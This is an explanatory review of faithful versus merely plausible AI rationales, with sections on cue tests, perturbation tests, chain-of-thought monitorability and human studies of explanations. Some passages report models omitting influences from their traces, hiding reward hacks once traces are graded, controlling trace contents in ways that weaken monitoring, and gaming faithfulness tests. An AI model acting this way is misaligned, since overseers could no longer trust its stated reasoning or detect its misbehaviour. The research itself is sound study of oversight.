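# Whether people choose faithful or merely plausible rationales when selecting among AI models

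## What faithful and plausible rationales are

Artificial intelligence (AI) models often present reasons with their answers. A language model, which generates text by predicting the next words, can write a paragraph supporting its answer, and an image classifier can come with a heat map of the regions that mattered most. People who compare models rely partly on these reasons. But a reason can convince its reader and still misdescribe the model, a problem that researchers in explainable AI (the study of how to make AI systems understandable) have discussed for years. It is an open question whether people choose models with accurate reasons or models with reasons that merely sound right.

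A *rationale* is any reason that a model, another program or a person gives for the model's answer. A *saliency map* marks the words or image regions that supposedly influenced a prediction most. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the answer is fixed, and sometimes a separate model writes it. A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can in principle shape the answer. The trace may not match the model's actual process, and some products add a second possible mismatch by showing users only a summary of the trace.

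### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing, gives the usual definitions. *Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper's example of a plausible rationale that may not be faithful comes from a text generator trained on explanations people have written. The generator learns to produce what a person would say, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case when a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

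Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A rationale simplifies the computation it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or group of inputs. Plausibility varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices its flawed reasoning.

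*Correctness* is a separate matter again: it concerns only whether the answer is right.

### A loan model that cites the wrong reason

A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model decides almost entirely by postcode, because in the bank's old records people from some districts repaid less often. Each decision comes with a one-sentence explanation that always cites income. A refusal counts as correct if the applicant would have failed to repay.

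Anna earns little, lives in one of those districts, and would have defaulted. The model refuses her, and the rationale given is "Income too low for the repayments". The decision is correct and the rationale is plausible, but it is unfaithful, because doubling Anna's income would not change the refusal, while changing her postcode would get her approved. Boris lives on the same street, earns well and would have repaid every instalment. If the bank has meanwhile installed an accurate explanation program, his refusal reads "Refused because of postcode". This rationale is faithful, but the decision is wrong. Most readers would also find postcode a poor ground for refusing credit, so the rationale is valuable to anyone deciding whether the bank should keep the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose incorrect predictions can come with faithful explanations.

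Checking the income sentence against past decisions may not reveal that it is unfaithful. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) studies explanations made of simple rules that imitate a model. In the simplest version, the *fidelity* of such an explanation is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same output. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model on every case and still hide the features users would object to. This can happen when other features carry the same information. For example, if an applicant's postcode can be worked out from income, rent and employer, then rules that mention only those three can reproduce the decisions of a model that uses postcode.

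A rationale can even be accurate about one step and conceal the step that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a system in which one component selects words from a film review and another, which sees only those words, predicts whether the review is positive. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. In the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews, so the selecting component settles on "negative" because of that word and then passes on "disappointed", the kind of word a human annotator would have marked. It is true that the final prediction used only "disappointed". Replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", however, and the prediction flips. (The same paper argues against wide use of the word "rationale", partly because "rationalization" credits the model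 with a human intent it may not have.)

Real language models can behave much like the one in the loan example. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of inputs that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions without appearing as a reason in the trace. Across 2,500 loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one such pair, the model refused the loan because it considered the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, according to its trace, but in the trace for the approval it said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The net effect is small, so the traces may describe the model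 fairly well for most applicants, but most were unfaithful about religion in the cases where it changed the decision.

### Rating a rationale, accepting an answer, choosing a model

An *overseer* is a person who decides which model to approve, deploy or reward. Experimenters can ask an overseer how good an explanation the sentence about Anna's income is, or whether refusing Anna was right. They can also show the outputs of two loan models and ask which one the bank should use. Studies often collect one of these judgements and draw conclusions about another.

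The inference is weak for two reasons. A loan officer who knows Anna's history may accept the model's decision to refuse her a loan but think little of its rationale, or may like the rationale and still overrule the decision. Choosing a model also requires predicting how it will treat future applicants. Two models can both give an acceptable answer about Anna even if one of them later refuses everyone on Boris's street.

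Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, measured several judgements in one study. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Eighty-three participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the model's decision, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The extra material was accurate but gave no insight into the model's rule.

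The group that saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, against 69.5% in the other groups, and its satisfaction with the explanation averaged 34.2 points against 26.4. Its trust in the model (25.3 points) differed significantly only from that of the group with the least material (16.8). Ratings of racial fairness averaged 4.8 out of 7 in both groups with extra material and 3.9 in the group without. The accuracy statistics were therefore associated with higher fairness ratings but not with more agreement. Each group had fewer than thirty people, so the exact pattern deserves little weight. Participants also had no second model to choose instead.

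Lakkaraju and Bastani define misleading explanations at the level of the whole model. An explanation is misleading if, after reading it, the user's decision about whether to trust the model differs from the right decision for that model. Satisfaction scores and a handful of accepted answers are not enough to determine this. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes a similar criticism of research that uses language models to explain human choices. Accurate prediction is evidence that a model can predict, and readers' approval of its reasons is evidence that it can write good reasons, but a system could pass both tests without tracking why people made their choices.

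### When plausibility is evidence about a model

Plausibility is still useful when a rationale is faithful, because the overseer can learn from whether the model's reasons make sense. If the model really did refuse Boris because of his postcode, which is a bad reason, the bank has grounds to drop the model. If the rationale is invented, its plausibility reflects the skill of whoever or whatever wrote it, and the overseer learns nothing from it about the model's reasons.

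A sensible-looking rationale is much weaker evidence when an overseer cannot tell whether it is faithful, as an example with made-up numbers shows. An overseer thinks a loan model is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Faithful rationales look sensible for 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, while invented rationales look sensible 95% of the time whatever the model. A sensible rationale moves the odds from even to 4.5 to 1 in the model's favour if the overseer knows it is faithful, and leaves them even if the overseer knows it is invented. If 30% of rationales are faithful, for sound and unsound models alike, and the overseer cannot tell which, sensible rationales accompany 93.5% of sound models and 72.5% of unsound ones, and the odds move only to about 1.3 to 1. A senseless rationale is still useful evidence, since it accompanies 6.5% of sound models and 27.5% of unsound ones,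 which moves the odds to roughly 4 to 1 against the model. This difference in strength depends on invented rationales nearly always looking sensible, which is a fair assumption for fluent text but a much worse one for heat maps.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that faithful heat maps can score badly when researchers judge them by whether they look sensible. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, simple enough that anyone can read off exactly how much each pixel contributes. It scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a common test that checks whether the most influential pixel lies on the object. They then altered the weights of the pixel in the top left corner so that the score of every digit rose by the same amount. The classifications did not change, and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the largest contribution now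 came from the corner, so the Pointing Game score fell to 0%, even though the heat map was faithful both times. When a model works in a way that makes no sense to people, a faithful rationale makes no sense to them either, and so it scores badly on a test of plausibility.

When an overseer sees a nonsensical rationale, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that generated the explanation, according to Gilpin and colleagues, cited in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). The overseer cannot tell which by visual inspection, according to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because if they understood the model they would not need the rationale. Establishing faithfulness requires tests on the model itself, such as changing the postcode and checking whether the decision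 changes.

Unfaithful rationales can still help people pick out right answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users do better with this heat map because the nicer-looking highlights go with right answers, but the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer. Good performance by users therefore doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful. A bank clerk with such a display could catch more wrong refusals without knowing whether the model relied on income or postcode.

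### Measuring how well people separate right answers from wrong ones

Two rates describe how people accept answers. H is the share of right answers that they accept. F, the *false acceptance rate*, is the share of wrong answers that they accept; some papers call it "misjudgment" or the "false positive rate". Either number alone is easy to misread, since a person who accepts everything has a perfect H. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a tone in noise, separates two things that the rates mix together. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. *Response bias*, written c, is a general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. Stanislaw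 and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means that the person accepts answers readily, and a positive c means that they are cautious. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses these meanings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, keeps the minus sign.

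| Invented condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Rationale that makes every answer look better | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Rationale that flatters wrong answers most | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| Rationale that exposes errors | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The rationale that makes every answer look better leads people to accept many more right answers, but doesn't help them tell right from wrong. Their share of correct judgements falls from 70% to 67.5% if half the model's answers are right, but rises from 70% to 81.5% if nine in ten are. An experiment that uses mostly correct answers can therefore make a merely persuasive rationale look helpful. An experiment that uses only wrong answers can measure F but not d′.

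Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if a person's impressions of right and of wrong answers both follow bell curves of equal width, and that researchers cannot check this with a plain yes-or-no task. Rates of 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers commonly adjust them by half a trial.

When people choose between one right and one wrong answer shown side by side, their general readiness to say "correct" doesn't affect the result. The share of right picks therefore measures sensitivity directly, provided that people don't lean towards either option beforehand. A d′ of 1.05 corresponds to about 77% right picks. Side-by-side comparison doesn't remove any preference for the rationale that reads better.

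## How a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer

A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Suppose the bank in the loan example switches to a language model and asks it whether to lend to Boris. The model computes "refuse" as the most likely next word. When the bank asks why, the model predicts a good reply from the application, its own refusal and the new question. Its training text contains many explanations of refused loans, most of which cite income or debt, so it writes a sentence about income. No step in this process compares that sentence with the computation that led to "refuse".

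The model still has some access to that computation, because while it writes its explanation it can draw on internal values it calculated when it read the application. These values may still reflect what influenced its answer, but ordinary training doesn't reward the model for reporting them. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the plausibility of model explanations to the range of human writing in the training data and to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly.

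They also give a small example in which a model's explanation changed to fit its answer. The model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When "plausible" was option B, it chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common feature of football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders typically take throws. The position of the option seems to have affected the model's choice more than anything about football did.

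In a long calculation, a model may need the intermediate results it has written in its reasoning trace. But if it could have answered without the trace, the trace may be little more than a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer.

Training on approval can also widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and what produced its answer. A rater who compares two explanations of Boris's refusal sees only the text. If raters prefer the sentence about income to a blunt one about postcode, training makes sentences about income more common without changing the postcode's influence. Agarwal and colleagues worry that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers in this direction.

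The same thing can happen to traces if training grades them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about one small training run of this kind. During the run, the share of reward hacks (solutions that exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while hacking vocabulary in the traces fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the grading is the likely cause.

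Hiding the trace from the grader may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways traces could stop being informative. One is that the same model writes both the trace and the graded answer, so habits trained into the answer can spread to the trace. Another is latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal numbers without writing it down.

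### Planting a hint

In a cue test, experimenters ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether the rationale mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the rationale omits something that changed the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. One hint was to put the right option first in every worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern to a wrong answer and wrote explanations supporting that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

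Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran cue tests on models that write long traces before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and those from DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models are nearly two years old. In their loan experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues made the same comparison on a later model, using the applicant's religion as the cue instead of a hint, and most of those traces also omitted it.

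A low disclosure rate is good evidence that a model's rationales omit influences on its answers, but a high rate is harder to interpret because a model can mention a hint in passing, claim to ignore it, and follow it anyway. The test also does not measure influences other than the planted hints.

Scoring rules can also distort measures of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) describes a test, similar to the cue test, that inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. An explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word. A model that copies the whole question into every explanation would almost certainly pass. An explanation also passes by default if the answer doesn't change, so a model gets a better faithfulness score if the inserted words rarely change its answers. For models trained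 to follow instructions, the answer stayed the same in 10% to 70% of cases.

### Cutting, corrupting and masking

Perturbation tests alter the rationale instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the rationale short and asked for the answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same however much of the rationale is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't need the rationale to reach it. They also paraphrased the rationale and replaced it with meaningless filler.

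Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran the simplest version of this test on four models, using 100 grade-school math problems. Each model solved each problem with a reasoning trace, then answered again with only the final number. A trace counted as faithful if the two answers differed. The faithfulness scores were 0.54 for GPT-5.2, 0.44 for DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.26 for Gemini-3-flash-preview.

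With five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose to 0.89, while the other models' scores changed by about 0.1 or less. Claude's jump is hard to believe because the five traces came from the same prompt and settings as the single one, so the average score should have been about the same. GPT-5.2 and Claude also got only 78% of these easy problems right with a single trace, possibly because the software misread some of their answers. The ranking of the four models is therefore not very reliable.

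The measure would still be a problem in a cleaner experiment. A model that can do a sum in one step scores zero even if it then writes out exactly how it did it, while a muddled trace that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets the maximum score. Mehta acknowledges that the test shows whether reasoning was necessary and that a "faithful" trace can contain logical errors.

A necessary trace can also omit an important reason for the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why the model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). Suppose the bank's model needs its trace to work out Boris's monthly repayments, but applies a larger safety margin to applicants from his postcode. Removing the trace would ruin the arithmetic and change the decision, so the trace would pass the perturbation test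 even if it never mentioned the postcode. A cue test that changed only the postcode would be more likely to expose the omission.

For rationales that consist of highlighted words, the equivalent test hides those words and counts how often the answer flips. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, used it to compare keywords that a model names on request with keywords from attribution methods, which calculate each word's influence from the model's internals. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test didn't work at first because two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, were so biased toward one label that hiding every word of the input changed none of their answers, so no rationale could have scored well.

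After further training on the task, the test gave usable results. Hiding the keywords that Mistral named flipped 16% of its answers, compared with 27% for randomly chosen words and 50% for words picked by the best attribution method. The models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the input, which lowers their score for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Even so, the attribution methods scored higher than the models' own lists in nearly every comparison.

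A model can also pass a faithfulness test by not committing to an answer. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) removed the keywords that a medical model had named as essential and gave it credit if it then replied that it lacked information. Meditron, which performed poorly on their other measures, scored 0.59 on a set of pain-management cases because it usually replied "unknown".

### Newer measurements

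Recent work on traces mostly measures *monitorability*, which is how accurately a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour. This is less demanding than faithfulness, because a trace may misdescribe much of the computation and still contain a sentence that reveals a reward hack. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, includes tests that intervene on the input, much as cue tests do. It found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues found that traces tended to be longer when a hint went undisclosed, which doesn't contradict this result because they compared responses from the same model.

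In March 2026, OpenAI published another encouraging result, from a test of whether models could control what their traces contained when told to. A model that can't do this would struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The models' control was surprisingly poor, and it declined with more post-training and longer thinking. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its trace, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

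By the autumn the evidence looked worse. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In November an OpenAI team studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). The study tracks how well a model reasons without a written trace and how well it can control its trace.

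Models reasoned better without a trace as the perplexity of the base model fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers lower it whenever they build a stronger base model. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace, which qualifies the reassuring result from March. The OpenAI team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and reasoning without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several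 of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Someone comparing a stronger model with a weaker one has less reason to assume that the stronger model needed the steps it wrote down. But a model may use its written steps even when it could have answered without them, so none of this proves that any particular trace is unfaithful.

### Tests that rank explanations in opposite orders

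Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show why it is difficult to give each model a single faithfulness score, even for highlighted inputs, which are much simpler than traces. They prove that any two of three established criteria can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

*Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score for its answer when the model sees only the highlighted inputs. A small drop is good because it means those inputs are nearly enough for the answer. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the model sees everything except the highlighted inputs, so a large drop is good because it means the model depended on them. The third criterion, *infidelity*, checks whether the importance values in an explanation predict how the score changes when the input changes.

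A hypothetical loan model shows how the first two can conflict. The model uses an applicant's district and debt, and it can determine the district from either the postcode or the employer's address. Given the postcode, employer's address and debt, it assigns refusal a probability of 0.9. The probability is 0.5 given only the district and 0.3 given only the debt.

| Highlighted input | Refusal probability with only this input | Refusal probability without this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
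|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The explanation that highlights postcode scores better on sufficiency, but the one that highlights debt scores better on comprehensiveness, because the model can still infer the district from the employer's address when the postcode is removed. Neither result is a measurement error. An auditor looking for discrimination by district would want to know how far the postcode alone pushes the model towards refusal, while an applicant who wants a different decision may care more about what happens when one input changes.

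Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the phrase "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, and that anyone who uses a criterion must justify those choices for their setting. They examine the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they reject, stating the principal reasons. The legal setting supports some choices about how to test such a notice but leaves others unresolved.

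Their proof concerns explanations of a single output, but the ranking of whole models can also reverse from one test to another. Yeo and colleagues scored two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, on 100 commonsense questions. Both got 76% of the answers right. On the test with inserted words, the larger model scored 59 and the smaller one 57. On a test that compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation, the larger model scored 15 and the smaller one 89. Saying that one model is more faithful than another therefore means little without specifying the test, the type of rationale and the task.

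### Do plausible rationales tend to be faithful?

If a model's stated reasons matched what produced its answer, choosing models by how convincing their reasons sound would be a reasonable shortcut. The most direct evidence that the two can differ comes from Yeo and colleagues' October 2024 study, which introduced a faithfulness measure based on *activation patching*. The researchers run the model on a question, then on a version with a few words replaced so that a different answer is right. They copy one internal value from the first run into the second and record how much this restores the original output. Repeating this across words and layers gives a map of which internal values matter. They make one map for the answer and one for the explanation, and they rate the explanation as more faithful the more similar the maps are.

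Across six Gemma-2 models, plausibility correlated positively with faithfulness on this measure in both tasks, and more strongly in the one about sentences that defy common sense. The paper urges caution because the sample is small, and there are other reasons for doubt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not a person, judged plausibility, with reference explanations for comparison. One of the six statements it rated was that the explanation accurately described how the AI model works, which it had no way of checking. Also, similar maps show that the answer and the explanation drew on similar internal values, not that the explanation is true.

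General ability alone could also explain the correlation, since larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures. A correlation across a wide range of models may not help in choosing between two good ones. In one example from the paper, two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model answered a question about what kind of parents make the happiest child. The version trained to follow instructions wrote that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment. The version without that training gave the same answer with a clumsy sentence about how birth, sex and adoption all relate to parents, but its explanation scored higher for faithfulness, at 0.70 compared with 0.56.

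In a study published in April 2025, Shailya and colleagues scored six small models on two medical datasets. They measured plausibility by similarity to an expert's explanation and stability when they repeated or reworded the question, so again no readers gave ratings. Their faithfulness score combined three tests, including the one that Meditron could pass by answering "unknown". On the pain-management cases, Gemma ranked first in plausibility (0.79) but fourth in faithfulness (0.23), while Llama3 ranked fourth in plausibility (0.76) and first in faithfulness (0.58). Someone who chose Gemma over Llama3 for its plausibility would therefore have got a model that scored 0.03 higher on plausibility but 0.35 lower on faithfulness.

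On the second dataset, a set of questions about biomedical research, Gemma ranked first for both plausibility and faithfulness. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.49 for the pain cases and 0.83 for the research questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only six models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual threshold, but the evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness are loosely related, with large exceptions.

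Fayyaz and colleagues' study, also from October 2024, offers evidence on both sides. Words that human annotators had marked as important are plausible rationales almost by definition. After the models were trained further, hiding these words flipped more answers than hiding the model's own keywords in all nine combinations of model and task. On the sentence task, hiding the annotators' words flipped 51% of Llama-3's answers, while hiding its own keywords flipped 22%. A model that has learned a task well may rely on much the same words as people do, in which case a plausible rationale has a good chance of being faithful.

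But on a task about medical biographies, the keywords Llama-3 named matched those chosen by humans better than any attribution method's keywords did. Hiding Llama-3's keywords flipped 16% of answers, while hiding the best attribution method's keywords flipped 19%. With only about a hundred biographies, that difference could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that Llama-3's more plausible keywords were also more faithful.

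All three studies used models that are small by current standards, and the two that compared explanations across models looked at explanations written on request, not the long reasoning traces of the newest systems. Plausibility may still help to screen out poor models, since the two models with the least plausible explanations of the pain cases were also the two least faithful. The other four models' plausibility scores were within 0.03 of each other, but the most faithful of them scored about two and a half times as high on faithfulness as the least faithful.

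## Whether people can tell a faithful rationale from an invented one

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by changing the model's input or deleting part of its trace. Most people who compare models only read what the models wrote. That would be enough if faithful rationales looked different from invented ones, and several experiments offer evidence on whether people notice a difference.

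### Explanations that are false on purpose

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters who needed a headline. For each of two articles, participants read eleven responses, mostly from GPT-3.5. Some explained the headline before giving it and some explained it afterwards. For two of the responses, the prompt had told the model to make up a false reason that differed from the logic it had actually followed.

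Participants first rated each response separately on whether it made sense, whether it helped them choose a headline and whether they trusted the assistant. None of these ratings differed significantly between types of response (p = 0.86 for making sense, 0.92 for helpfulness and 0.60 for trust). Ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5, even for responses with false explanations.

The result changed when the same people ranked responses side by side by trustworthiness. They ranked the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones, and ranked a response that claimed to have thought deeply but gave no reasons lower still. People choosing between models often compare them side by side, so the rankings may be more relevant to that choice than the separate ratings.

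Participants probably did not detect unfaithfulness, though. Sharma and colleagues did not check any explanation against the model's real process, and they acknowledge that even the ordinary explanations may not describe it. A model told to write a fake explanation may well write a strange one. In one version, GPT-3.5 had to justify its headline by referring to unrelated articles. Each prompt also produced its own headline, so some of the differences in rank may reflect the headlines. The rankings show only that people can spot an explanation that sounds less plausible.

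Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, used invented but sensible-sounding explanations. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, then saw predictions they were told came from an AI. There was no AI, and the researchers had deliberately made half the predictions wrong. Half the participants also read "bogus explanations", which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

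Some of these explanations mentioned the singer's emotive delivery or the song's tempo, although the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out the discrepancy, and a few listed musical features when asked what the AI had based its predictions on. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, 16 called the explanations plausible, though six of them added a reservation, usually that the AI had too little information to predict well.

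People who read the explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI (a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 without explanations), but fewer of them ever switched from their own guess to the AI's (7 of 40, against 10 of 40). These differences were not statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues had no group that read genuine explanations, so their experiment can't show whether people would have rated those higher. It does show that readers can miss a fairly clear sign that an explanation is invented, at least when nobody asks them to look for one.

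### Asking readers to rate faithfulness

Another approach is to ask people directly how faithful an explanation is. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate 100 classifications of possible hate speech, each shown in four versions. One version gave only the label from BERT, an older language model. The other three included an explanation from a GPT model that worked alone, with BERT's label, or with both the label and SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word influenced a prediction.

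Participants' ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (r below 0.03). Their trust was almost as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right (96% to 98% of the level). Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale but didn't make people any better at judging actual faithfulness.

Aziz had expected people to rate the GPT explanations as more plausible than faithful, but they did not do so consistently, and with SHAP scores they rated them as more faithful than plausible. A likely reason is that readers who can't check faithfulness judge both qualities from the same general impression, and that word scores make an explanation look more technical and therefore more faithful.

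The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The thesis defined faithfulness by the words human annotators had marked as reasons to call a post hateful. Those words show what people find plausible, but the model may have used others. The sample was also very small, with only eight raters.

Questionnaires can fail to measure faithfulness even when they have items labeled "faithfulness". In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) gave four groups of 25 people different kinds of reasoning for the same five questions. One group read real traces from DeepSeek-R1, another read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, a third read its post-hoc explanations of them, and the last read correct steps that an algorithm had assembled. The two "faithfulness" items asked whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether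 it agreed with the facts provided.

| Text that participants read | No major gaps (higher is better) | Consistent with the facts (higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own trace | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary by GPT-4o-mini | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanation by GPT-4o-mini | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Steps assembled by an algorithm | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

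The trace is the only text in the table that R1 wrote before its answer, and it got the lowest scores. Traces can also misdescribe a model, so this one may not have been the most faithful text. But readers gave higher scores to tidy accounts written by a different program, probably largely because raw traces are long and repetitive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, likewise found that participants considered traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

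Developers already use such ratings to promote their methods. *R2IF* (2026) introduces a way of training models to call software tools and adopts a rating framework from Bhambri and colleagues. Eight evaluators gave the new method 4.775 for "faithfulness" and the original model 2.775. These scores are evidence that the reasoning reads well, so a company that used them to judge faithfulness would be selecting its models for plausibility.

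### Guessing which steps of a trace mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) compared readers' beliefs about how sentences in a reasoning trace affect later ones with measurements on the model. They deleted one sentence from a trace, let the model continue, and checked whether the meaning of a later sentence changed. They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions based on traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 solved grade-school math problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the changed target sentence.

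Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Technical education, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Pooling people's answers helped only a little. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time (the paper's abstract says 42%).

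In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The target depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that was deleted, the model began its next sentence with a question about what to work out first. Deleting the natural choice, an earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the distance, didn't change the target, presumably because the distance was still in the question.

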